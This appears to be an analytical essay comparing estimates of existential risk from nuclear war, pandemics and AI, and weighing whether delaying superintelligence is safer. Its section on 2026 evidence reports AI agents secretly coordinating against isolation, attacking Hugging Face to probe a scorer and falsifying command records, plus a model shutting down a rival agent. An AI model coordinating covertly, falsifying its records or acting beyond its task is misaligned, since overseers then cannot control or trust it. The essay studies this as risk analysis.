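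| Danger | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts | Ord (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% | 0.1% |
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% | 10% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | – | 0.01% | – | 3.3% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | – | 0.0018% | – | 0.01% |
| Other natural causes | 0.05% | – | 0.0043% | – | 0.01% |
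| All dangers | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% | 17% |

Most of these figures come from Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute. The experts' totals come from the Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, and their nuclear figures come from its nuclear post. Hadshar's post counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while the nuclear post counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The nuclear post must be right, because 88 superforecasters answered the questions about AI.

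The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but AI about five times as likely to cause extinction. Their medians imply that roughly one AI catastrophe in six would end in extinction, compared with one nuclear catastrophe in 54. This makes sense if they expected people in the far south, the Arctic or on remote islands to survive a nuclear war. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* suggests that they rated AI the greater extinction risk because it could deliberately hunt down survivors.

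The specialists' figures do not show this reversal, because AI experts gave AI a higher chance of causing a catastrophe, and of causing extinction, than nuclear experts gave nuclear weapons. But each group was rating the danger it studies, and only 13 nuclear experts and about 30 AI experts answered these questions.

The superforecasters also expected the two dangers to develop differently. They put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe at 0.5% by 2030, 1.83% by 2050 and 4% by 2100, a fairly steady risk of about 0.05% a year. They put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 0.01% by 2030 and 0.73% by 2050, so they expected most of the danger from AI to come in the second half of the century.

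None of these numbers is strictly a baseline risk, because participants forecast what would happen in the real world, where AI was bound to improve. They listed the effect of advanced AI on nuclear war as one of their uncertainties, and a pathogen designed with AI would presumably count as an engineered pathogen. If AI makes such dangers worse overall, the non-AI rows overstate the risk in a world without it. The pathogen rows are also weaker because they come from a single survey taken after the main tournament, without its months of debate. The Institute left those questions out of the tournament because its funders feared that discussing them might spread dangerous information.

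### Doubts about the tournament

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of debate, neither group had changed the other's views much, despite the incentives to persuade. They suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, especially on questions that nobody could check for decades. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They also overestimated how worried other people were.

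Participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and biology too. This suggests that a general sense of how dangerous the world is influenced all of a person's answers, though some people may also have had better reasons on every subject.

Who took part also matters. According to comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The comments also say that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Experts who volunteer for a contest about the end of humanity and finish it may be unusually worried about the subject. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, says in an account quoted by Astral Codex Ten that he noticed nobody with substantial expertise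 in machine learning and that the discussion was spread too thinly over 59 questions.

When the Institute asked members of the public for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk fell by a factor of about a million. An Institute employee said in reply to a comment that experts and superforecasters would probably be less affected, since they had thought about the subject before or were used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but an effect a thousand times weaker would still change an estimate by a factor of 1,000.

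### What the accuracy study changes

*What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports results for the 38 short-run tournament questions that the Forecasting Research Institute could check by mid-2025. Superforecasters badly underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, they gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results that occurred. The experts did better, at 24.6%, but also underestimated progress.

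Even so, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. The experts expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that assumes nothing will change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen.

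The study also tested whether people who forecast short-run events more accurately gave higher or lower risks for 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so the study gives no reason to prefer either the superforecasters' 1% estimate for extinction or the experts' 6%.

One reason to distrust the superforecasters' figures for AI is that they relied on slower progress than the world has seen. During the tournament, the superforecasters who later answered a follow-up survey gave a median chance of 0.225% that AI would cause extinction by 2100. In the survey, their median was more than four times as high, at 1%, on the assumption that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined there as AI that can cheaply replace human labour, arrives by 2070. Nobody asked the same question about catastrophe, but the superforecasters' 2.13% for AI would only have to double to overtake their 4% for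 nuclear weapons, so their ranking of nuclear weapons above AI is fragile. However, when the Institute contacted a few participants again in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, most did not want to change their forecasts, according to Astral Codex Ten.

Superforecasters gave a 1.5% chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by the end of 2024, and nuclear experts gave 2%. No such attack happened, as both groups expected, but this is almost no evidence about whether the risk of nuclear catastrophe by 2100 is 4% or 8%.

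Later forecasts are hard to put in the same table because they cover different outcomes. In 2024 Samotsvety estimated the chance that each danger would kill more than a million people in a single year during the next decade. War came first, at 23%, followed closely by natural pandemics. AI was at 10%, though individual forecasters ranged from 1% to 40%, and biological weapons were at 2.2%. These figures overlap, since an AI-designed virus released during a world war would count under AI, war and biological weapons. The Lancet commission's totals from October 2026 cannot replace the tournament's probabilities either, because they measure lost years of healthy life.

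### Why the estimates are so far apart

Some people put the chance of extinction from all known dangers other than AI at under 0.01% a century. Their best argument is that killing everyone is extremely hard. To bring 8.3 billion people down to 5,000, a disaster would have to kill 99.99994% of them. Epidemics after the arrival of Europeans killed about 90% of the indigenous people of the Americas, but the survivors' descendants are alive today. Smoke and viruses also can't search for survivors. A nuclear winter would end eventually, and a virus that needs human hosts would die out when it ran short of them, after which anyone in a well-stocked bunker could come out.

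This argument works well against any single known disaster, but a figure as low as 0.01% is very hard to justify. It is no higher than the ceiling that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues set for natural causes, so it allows for almost no risk from nuclear war or engineered pathogens. The superforecasters, the less worried group, gave medians for the four non-AI dangers in the table that add up to about 0.09%, mostly because of nuclear weapons. Anyone who accepts the low figure must also be almost certain that the reasoning behind it is sound. If someone is 99% sure of the reasoning but thinks the risk is 5% if it is wrong, the 1% of doubt alone contributes 0.05%, five times the whole estimate.

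People who give high estimates, such as Ord's 7% without AI, rely mainly on new or still unknown dangers. A century ago, hardly anyone would have believed a weapon could threaten all of humanity, and biotechnology may produce something as surprising. Unlike an earthquake or an ordinary epidemic, an engineered pathogen could have a designer who wanted it to reach everyone. Samotsvety's forecasters tried to list everything that could plausibly go wrong, but still gave a 21% chance that an unlisted cause would kill over a million people in a year.

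Disasters can also combine. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* argues that an existential catastrophe may come from many interacting weaknesses in society, some of which would never appear on a list of dangers. For example, a nuclear war could halt vaccine production just before a severe pandemic, and an estimate that treats the two separately will miss much of the harm. This is a good reason to distrust the low total, but it does not by itself support 7%. Even ÓhÉigeartaigh, who takes such combinations seriously, calls total extinction "a very high bar" for several of these threats acting together.

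Much of the spread in these estimates comes from multiplying several uncertain judgments. To estimate the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen, a forecaster has to judge whether anyone can make one that is lethal enough, whether someone will want to release it, how far it will spread, and whether any isolated group will survive. If two people differ by a factor of four in the same direction at each step, their answers will differ by a factor of 256. Ord's 3.3% is about 330 times the superforecasters' 0.01%, though part of the gap exists because his estimate covers a broader outcome and a slightly longer period.

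Estimates of global catastrophe involve fewer such steps, because forecasters don't have to work out what would happen to the last survivors. Forecasters also disagree less about catastrophe than about extinction. Nuclear experts' estimate of the chance that nuclear weapons would cause extinction was about seven times the superforecasters' estimate, but their estimate of the chance that the weapons would kill a tenth of humanity was only twice as high.

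## What AI adds, and how to charge a harm that has several causes

A nuclear war could begin with bad advice from an AI system. Counting each catastrophe once keeps that war from appearing in the total twice, but it does not settle what to blame. A historian could blame the AI, the officers who trusted it, or the governments that kept their warheads ready to launch.

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, faced this problem in 2023. He had written that he might accept a 2% chance of existential catastrophe in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions. Some readers took the 2% as his estimate of the danger from AI, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked why it was so low. Aaronson's *Why am I not terrified of AI?* replied that the answer depends heavily on how one phrases the question. Even before AI, he gave a "way higher than 2%" chance to an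 existential catastrophe in the coming century, from nuclear war, runaway climate change, the collapse of ecosystems or something else. He thought the rise of AI had certainly not lowered that chance. He also expected AI to have some part in any catastrophe, because from this decade on it would be part of everything people do. But he saw only about a 2% chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central causal role in human extinction, and a similar or higher chance that it would play a central role in saving humanity.

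So Aaronson's 2% is not his estimate of the risk AI adds, because being the central cause of a catastrophe is different from raising the chance of one. Nor can it be compared directly with his larger figure, which covers all existential catastrophes, while the 2% covers only extinction. Suppose the chance of an existential catastrophe this century is 10% without AI and 11% with it. AI could play some part in all 11 percentage points and be the central cause of 2, yet add only 1, if it also prevented a tenth of the catastrophes that would have happened without it. A campaigner could quote 11%, 2% or 1% as "the risk from AI", and each would be correct in some sense.

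People may never agree on what counts as a central cause, but they don't need to agree to estimate how much risk AI adds. Aaronson imagines the survivors of a catastrophe sitting around a fire, still arguing about how much AI had to do with it. He compares this to the decline of American democracy, in which Facebook's recommendation algorithm may have played a part without being what most people would call the main cause.

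AI can add to the total risk of catastrophe directly, if systems escape human control and do harm that no person asked for. It can also amplify older dangers by helping someone make a virus, shut down a power grid or fight a war. Blame is especially hard to divide in these cases because the older dangers have causes of their own.

### One epidemic, two culprits

In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) collected forecasts of one amplified danger. They asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The participants then estimated it again, first assuming that large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, had gained certain abilities, and then assuming that safeguards were in place. According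 to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, 59% of the experts knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate.

| What the experts assumed | Median yearly risk |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make the virus, but safeguards are in place | 0.4% |

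The 0.4% should be compared with the 1.25%, because the experts gave both on the assumption about influenza. Under the safeguards, AI companies would defend their models against "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules, and the law would require companies that make synthetic DNA and other genetic material to check who orders it and what they order.

The 0.3% is probably close to a baseline risk, since most of the experts did not expect the abilities in question before 2030, but like the tournament's forecasts, it is not strictly one. The outcome is also far smaller than a global catastrophe, as an epidemic would have to kill about 8,000 times as many people to reach a tenth of humanity.

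In the influenza scenario, the risk rises by 0.95 percentage points, from 0.3% to 1.25%. Someone who worries about AI can attribute the whole rise to AI, because it would not have happened without the new ability. Someone who worries about biosecurity can attribute 0.85 points, or 89% of the rise, to weak safeguards, because good ones would have brought the risk down to 0.4%, and the two shares then add up to 189%.

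Both people have counted correctly. Most of the extra epidemics need both a capable AI model and a gap in the safeguards. Removing either one would prevent them, so each person counts them in full. Similarly, if an explosion needs both a gas leak and a spark, preventing either one would prevent all of the damage.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, makes such shares add up to 100%. It gives each cause its average effect over all the orders in which the causes could arrive. To use it here, we also need to know the risk with good safeguards and without the new AI ability, which we'll assume is 0.25% for illustration.

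| | Weak safeguards | Good safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Without the new AI ability | 0.3% | 0.25% (invented) |
| With the new AI ability | 1.25% | 0.4% |

The risk in the worst of these four situations is 1 percentage point higher than in the best. The AI ability adds 0.15 points if safeguards are good and 0.95 if they are weak, an average of 0.55. Weak safeguards add 0.05 points without the AI ability and 0.85 with it, an average of 0.45. The shares now add up to 1 point, with 55% going to AI and 45% to weak safeguards.

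But these shares are of very little use to a government. Stopping AI from gaining the ability would cut the yearly risk by 0.95 points if safeguards were weak and by 0.15 if they were good, but in neither case by 0.55. A government would do better to ask how much each remedy would prevent, given what is already in place. On these numbers, either remedy alone would achieve most of the reduction in risk, and adding the other would achieve little more.

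The government would also have to ask which remedies are still available. By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had matched the top team on the virology test, which most participants had not expected until after 2030. It was therefore too late to keep AI below that level when Williams and colleagues published their study in July. The other assumption may still be false, though, because doing well on the test does not mean that a model can teach half of all non-experts to make influenza. The remaining remedies are the safeguards. The 0.4% figure covers protections on AI models and checks on DNA orders together, so we can't tell from it whether AI companies or DNA suppliers would reduce the risk more. It also means that the 0.85 points can't all be blamed on "weak biosecurity", since weak protections on AI are partly responsible.

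### How firm the epidemic figures are

Other evidence makes the size of the rise uncertain. In mid-2025 the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial of how much LLMs improve people's skills in a biology laboratory. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. They thought that if a later trial found a fivefold benefit from AI, the chance of an outbreak would be about twice as high. It makes sense for the risk to rise less than the skill if an attacker needs more than laboratory skill. Someone who can grow a virus may still have no wish to release it, or no workable plan for doing so.

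Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is more worried. In a reply reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he writes that his company has seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials", which test how much AI helps people with such work. He was defending Anthropic's safety record, partly by arguing that it loses customers because of its strict biological filters. But his claim is compatible with the Active Site result, because AI models have improved a great deal since mid-2025.

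*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* combines historical cases with expert estimates and reaches figures similar to those of Williams and colleagues. It considers only attackers who act alone. If AI enabled another 10% of people with science degrees to make pathogens as complex as influenza, and helped them plan attacks, the yearly chance of such an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The paper equates this increase with 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, or less than 0.02% of humanity. A forecaster of global catastrophe would still have to estimate the chance of an epidemic hundreds of times worse, and AI might raise that chance by a different factor.

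### The case for calling AI an amplifier

Kapoor and Narayanan would rather strengthen society's defences than treat such dangers as "AI risk". Their October 2026 essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, gives evidence of poor preparation for pandemics. A 2019 report warned of a respiratory pathogen that could kill 50 to 80 million people, and estimated that adequate preparation would cost most countries only $1 to $2 per person per year. At least 11 high-level panels and commissions have made recommendations since 2009, but governments never carried out most of them. Even after Covid, governments paid for only a fraction of what was needed. Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that voters reward politicians more for relief after a disaster than for preparation before it.

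Narayanan and Kapoor consider cybersecurity even worse prepared. Its specialists have no tradition of modelling catastrophes, and the insurance market Lloyd's excludes severe state-backed attacks. Five years ago, Narayanan was already teaching Princeton undergraduates that a chain of failures could take down essentially the whole internet for a long time. He and Kapoor do not deny that AI makes this worse. They think Amodei's warning about swarms of AI agents "taking over the entire internet" deserves study, and complain that cybersecurity researchers are not interested.

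There is a good case that the weakness is old, but AI can still add a lot of risk. In the epidemic study, the yearly risk rose from 0.3% to 1.25% with the new AI ability, while the safeguards stayed equally weak.

The long record of neglect also counts against the remedy that Kapoor and Narayanan prefer. If 11 panels could not persuade governments to spend $2 per person on pandemics, a twelfth may not either. Only a few companies make the most capable AI models, so a government might find it easier to require filters on those models than to rebuild public health around the world. But a filter on one company's model doesn't affect a rival model that anyone can download and alter, while a laboratory that screens its orders can stop a customer no matter which model advised them. A sensible government would want both, and would put additional money into whichever was further behind.

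### Nielsen's argument about power

Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, takes a related view but is much more worried about superintelligence. His *ASI existential risk* (2025) begins with a member of a doomsday cult who asks a superintelligence to design a virus as contagious as measles and as deadly as Ebola. He then works through the reasons people give for not worrying.

Armies and some open-source developers will want models without limits, so we can't rely on models refusing to help. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that for a few hundred dollars he could retrain an openly available model to be far more helpful in making pandemic agents. Nielsen admits that nobody knows whether such a virus is possible, but viruses with each of the properties exist, and researchers once accidentally made a strain of mousepox that killed every vaccinated mouse. The Japanese cult Aum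 Shinrikyo wanted to end the world, and it had more than 10,000 recruits, many of them educated. One historian writes that police found enough of the nerve agent sarin in its possession to kill over four million people.

Nielsen thinks the best reply is that society will adapt, by screening genetic sequences, controlling equipment and using superintelligence for defence. People have dealt with most dangerous inventions by adapting. He expects adaptation to work for a while and then fail if AI improves faster than institutions can.

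The virus is one example of what Nielsen calls a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easy technology that could end humanity or kill more than 90% of people. Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" is the idea that such recipes exist and can be found. Another of Nielsen's examples is an easily built nuclear bomb. Ted Taylor, a leading American nuclear weapons designer, believed a bomb could be so simple that he did not want to describe it. No amateur has built one, probably because bomb-grade uranium and plutonium are scarce. If AI removed that obstacle, thousands of groups might acquire bombs, and a small attack by one of them could set off a war between states.

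Nielsen thinks the underlying problem is "the power conferred by the machines", whether people or uncontrolled machines use it. He thinks that people who find rogue AI implausible have wrongly dismissed existential risk altogether, and that many of those who fear rogue AI have worked on the wrong problem. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to train a model's behavior. Paul Christiano helped invent it, partly to align AI. It made ChatGPT polite enough to become a hugely popular product, which helped start the race to build superintelligence.

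In a postscript, Nielsen answers readers who thought he denied that AI might go rogue. He accepts that it might, and that alignment reduces some dangers, but he objects to equating control of AI with safety from AI. A perfectly obedient superintelligence would still help whoever commanded it, and rival governments would give their systems conflicting orders.

He is right that alignment alone isn't enough, but he goes too far when he says that whether AI escapes control is "not fundamental", because it greatly affects which remedies work. An obedient system ends the world only if someone with access to it wants that or takes a terrible risk for some other reason, whereas a system with its own aims could do it without a cultist. It could also look for gaps in defences built against cultists, so DNA screening that stopped most human attackers might not stop it. Successful alignment would prevent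 some disasters that better defences would not.

Nielsen could reply that alignment also brings superintelligence closer, and the history of ChatGPT supports him. The strength of this argument about a side effect depends on whether the disasters that alignment prevents outweigh those that come with faster progress. He estimates neither. Kapoor and Narayanan would probably doubt the premise, because they expect AI to have about as much impact as the industrial revolution, which would leave institutions more time to adapt than Nielsen allows.

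### A danger with no counterpart

Many people who worry about AI reply to all of these arguments that AI escaping human control, unlike an epidemic, a cyberattack or a war, can't happen in a world without AI. In *The Problem*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) describe how AI might escape. They argue that AI progress will not stop at human ability, that a superintelligence would very probably pursue goals, and that present methods would very probably give it the wrong ones. They expect the result to be human extinction.

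If they are right, nearly all of this danger counts as added risk. There is no baseline to subtract, like the 0.3% for epidemics, although an AI takeover in 2040 might come before some other catastrophe that would have struck in 2070. The danger also doesn't come from society's neglect of an older problem. Even if the world had prepared perfectly for pandemics, a superintelligence with the wrong goals could still look for another way to achieve them.

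Sceptics doubt that the danger is so new. A Breakthrough Journal critique of RAND's study says that new risks usually look more like old ones than people admit. People have lost control of their societies before, to dictators and invading armies. But a dictator needs soldiers and officials who may desert, and he eventually dies. An AI system that could maintain itself would have neither weakness. No existing system can do this, so the comparison with dictators is much more reassuring about today's AI than about AI that could run its own power stations.

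The sceptics have a stronger point about the means of a takeover. In his 2026 lectures, Christiano lists hacking, politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons as areas in which AI systems might gain an advantage over people (Christiano 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). Human attackers already use versions of all of these. Better-defended computers would make a takeover harder, just as they make theft harder. So even a danger that exists only because of AI can have several causes, and some of its remedies lie outside AI.

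### The evidence from 2026

The best-documented case of AI agents escaping control happened in July 2026. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of data. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, the agents found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

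The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags. But they expected the automated scorer to check their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained in the wrong way. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had not built that check, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone. Some also found ways to falsify records of the commands they ran. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

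The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, so the details may change. The main facts are still hard to explain as amplification, because no criminal or hostile government asked for the attack. The attacking agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

Other incidents are weaker evidence. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. Because the models had been told their targets were not real, it is not clear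 that they escaped anyone's control. But the Hugging Face incident was not isolated. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) mentions further cases at OpenAI, including agents that communicated through an old wiki despite restrictions and agents that tried to upload malicious software to a public repository.

People draw very different conclusions from the attack. Christiano argues that it followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. The Breakthrough Journal writers see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. Whether the agents had anything like a will matters little for measuring added risk, because OpenAI did not want the attack and it would not have happened without AI. Christiano's exceptions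 matter more, because agents that break rules to pass a test may stop when the test is over, whereas agents that wanted power would have a reason to continue. The incident shows that hundreds of agents can coordinate against their developer's wishes, but it is much weaker evidence of how likely they are to want something catastrophic.

The attack also had several causes. OpenAI could have prevented it by training the agents differently, isolating them properly, or perhaps just removing the impossible tasks. Assigning a percentage of the blame to each cause would present the same problem as in the epidemic.

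So far, the danger from AI with catastrophic aims seems small, mainly because AI is not yet capable enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assessed the danger of misalignment in the company's models. One of its main claims was that the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harmful things unnoticed. The company rated the misalignment risk "low", up from "very low" in February, according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」*. In one controlled experiment, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model shut down a competing agent.

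In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined that assessment for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review but did neither.

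This is reassuring about the models of mid-2026. But if they are safe because they lack ability, the reassurance weakens as models become more capable. Good safeguards would have been a more lasting reason for confidence, provided they improved along with the models.

Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and concluded that its models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes their finding that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check the estimate, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out. One of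 the company's founders agreed that AI was speeding up its research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, again rates the catastrophic risk from the July models as low, but says they may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates research.

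Christiano thinks that if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could, the chance of a takeover would be roughly even, and that AI agents might overthrow a government as early as 2027. That date is an outlier even among the people who fear AI most, since Mother Jones reports that most of them expect such extreme dangers within a few years, not a few months. The superforecasters of 2022 expected most of the danger from AI to come after 2050. If METR is even roughly right about the pace at Anthropic, the superforecasters' timing looks much too late, though faster progress doesn't by itself show that AI will have catastrophic aims.

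## Whether waiting is safer: AI against the dangers it might remove

AI might also prevent catastrophes. Bostrom expects that a superintelligence aligned with human aims could help governments avoid wars, counter new biological weapons and foresee the results of their decisions. A delay that makes AI safer would also leave people facing those dangers without its help for longer. How much risk this adds depends on how dangerous the world is in the meantime.

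Scott Aaronson uses nuclear power to warn that holding a technology back can do more harm than the technology itself. Activists in the 1970s and 1980s fought nuclear power because they feared meltdowns and the spread of nuclear weapons. By making reactors slow and expensive to build, he argues, they forced the world to burn more fossil fuel and helped create today's climate crisis. But a reactor accident can't kill everyone, and people could have corrected the mistake of building too many reactors too soon, while they might not be able to correct the mistake of building an unsafe superintelligence.

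### When to stop waiting

We start with Binder's 2021 model of this choice because it is simple. In the model, people can build a superintelligence whenever they like. If the system is aligned, humanity is safe for good, and if not, humanity goes extinct. Until the launch, all other dangers together threaten extinction at a hazard rate *λ*, which we'll take to be constant. The aim is to choose the launch date that gives humanity the best chance of ending up safe.

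Let *q* be the chance that a superintelligence launched after *t* years would fail. To end up safe, humanity has to survive the wait and then succeed at the launch, so its chance is

*e*^(−*λt*) × (1 − *q*)

Suppose that safety research reduces *q* at a steady rate *k*. One more year of waiting then lowers the failure risk by about *kq*. It also brings a chance *λ* of extinction from something else, but this is a loss only if the launch would have succeeded, so the cost is *λ*(1 − *q*). Waiting is worthwhile until the benefit and the cost are equal:

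*kq* = *λ*(1 − *q*), so *q* = *λ*/(*k* + *λ*)

If safety research cuts the failure risk by 10% a year and the background risk is 0.1% a year, people should wait to launch until the failure risk falls to about 1%. If the background risk is 1% a year, they should launch when the failure risk is about 9%. The table shows what this means if the failure risk starts at 10%.

| Background risk | Best time to launch | Total risk if people launch now | Total risk if they wait |
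|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | After 23 years | 10% | 3.3% |
| 1% a year | After 1 year | 10% | Just under 10% |

At a given risk of failure, the choice between launching and waiting depends only on the ratio of *k*, the rate at which safety research reduces that risk, to *λ*, the background risk of extinction. Launching at a 10% risk of failure is justified only if the background risk is about 1.1% a year, or 67% over a century, or if AI is getting safer very slowly. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, it would be justified only if safety research reduced the failure risk by less than 1% a year.

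Few estimates of the background risk are that high. Excluding AI, Ord's figures come to about 7% a century, which gives a threshold of 0.7%. The superforecasters' medians for the dangers other than AI add up to about 0.09% by 2100, which would mean waiting until the failure risk is about 0.01%.

Binder also finds that if the background risk never falls towards zero, people should eventually launch, however dangerous the system is. A constant risk makes extinction certain in the end, so any chance of escape is better than none. This conclusion relies on two strong assumptions. One is that only superintelligence could make the world safe, although countries might also reduce their arsenals or get better at stopping epidemics. The other is that an aligned superintelligence would remove every other danger. Nielsen would dispute this, because rival governments could give obedient systems conflicting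 orders. If superintelligence removed only half of a 0.1% background risk, *λ* should include only that half, and the threshold would fall from 1% to 0.5%.

Governments may use a different threshold from humanity's. A government that feared its own destruction in a nuclear war might put *λ* at 1% a year and launch AI at a failure risk of 9%, when everyone else would be better off waiting until the risk fell to 1%. Binder concludes that sharing a safety technique could sometimes increase the danger. If the technique cut the failure risk from 15% to 8%, a government that had been holding back might launch at once.

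### What a year of delay costs

McAleese's *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* compares how much a year of delay would reduce the risk from AI with how much it would add from other dangers. He guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that researchers would need about 50 years to solve alignment. Each year of delay would then reduce the risk from AI by about 1 percentage point. Using Ord's estimates, he finds that the same year adds only 0.0001 points of risk from asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural dangers. Including nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage and natural pandemics raises the figure to 0.003 points, still about 300 times smaller than the reduction in AI risk. If those were the only other dangers, waiting 1,000 years would add only about 3 points.

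Other new technologies make delay riskier. McAleese combines Ord's estimates of 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 for unforeseen human-made dangers and 1 in 50 for other human-made dangers into a total risk of about 8% this century, close to Ord's 10% for AI. Superintelligence could protect people from these dangers if it came first and went well, but if it came last, people would have to survive the other technologies and then AI as well.

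This is an argument for hurrying, but hurrying also leaves less time to work on alignment. McAleese favors slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, a policy that Bostrom named "differential technological development". It could make the technologies arrive in a safer order without bringing superintelligence forward.

McAleese doesn't convert the 8% into a yearly figure, but spread evenly over a century it comes to roughly 0.09 points a year, about a tenth of the 1 point he thinks safety research would gain. On his figures, waiting the full 50 years would replace a 50% risk with one of about 4% or 5%. He reaches a similar conclusion without this calculation, writing that an extra year might be worthwhile even if nobody could slow the other technologies, but that a delay of several centuries probably would not.

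He calls his estimates very uncertain, but even if safety research were only a tenth as productive as he thinks, delay would remove about as much risk as it added. His assumption that the danger is spread evenly over the years is weaker. If a cheap way to make a lethal virus were about to become public, waiting through that year could add far more than 0.09 points of risk.

Delay might also fail to make AI safer. McAleese warns of a "hardware overhang", in which computers keep getting cheaper until many small groups can afford to build a superintelligence. Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could go wrong. Research might move to less careful countries or into secret military projects, governments might accuse each other of cheating, and a temporary ban might become permanent. A commenter on the forum version of his paper objected that many of these describe failed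 pauses, and that a successful one would also stop progress in chips and algorithms. That is true, but a government can only attempt a pause, so it has to consider that the attempt might fail.

### Going faster through a dangerous period

Slowing technology down might be a mistake for a more general reason. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) argues that faster progress can reduce the total risk of existential catastrophe even if it makes the next few years more dangerous.

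Suppose the danger each year depends only on how advanced technology is. The danger rises as people learn to make worse weapons, and later falls as they develop better defences. People have to pass through the dangerous levels of technology to reach the safer ones, and the faster they advance, the less time they spend in danger. If the dangerous period lasts 100 years at an average hazard rate of 0.1% a year, the chance of a catastrophe is about 9.5%. Getting through it in 50 years at the same average rate lowers that chance to about 4.9%.

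In symbols, let *δ*(*A*) be the hazard rate at technology level *A*, and *v*(*A*) the speed at which society passes through that level. The total hazard is

*X* = ∫ *δ*(*A*)/*v*(*A*) d*A*

and the chance of surviving is *e*^(−*X*). If the danger never falls far enough, *X* is infinite and a catastrophe is certain at any speed. Stopping progress altogether makes one certain too, because the world stays at a dangerous level for ever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its state in 1924. The danger might be much lower at first, but people would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

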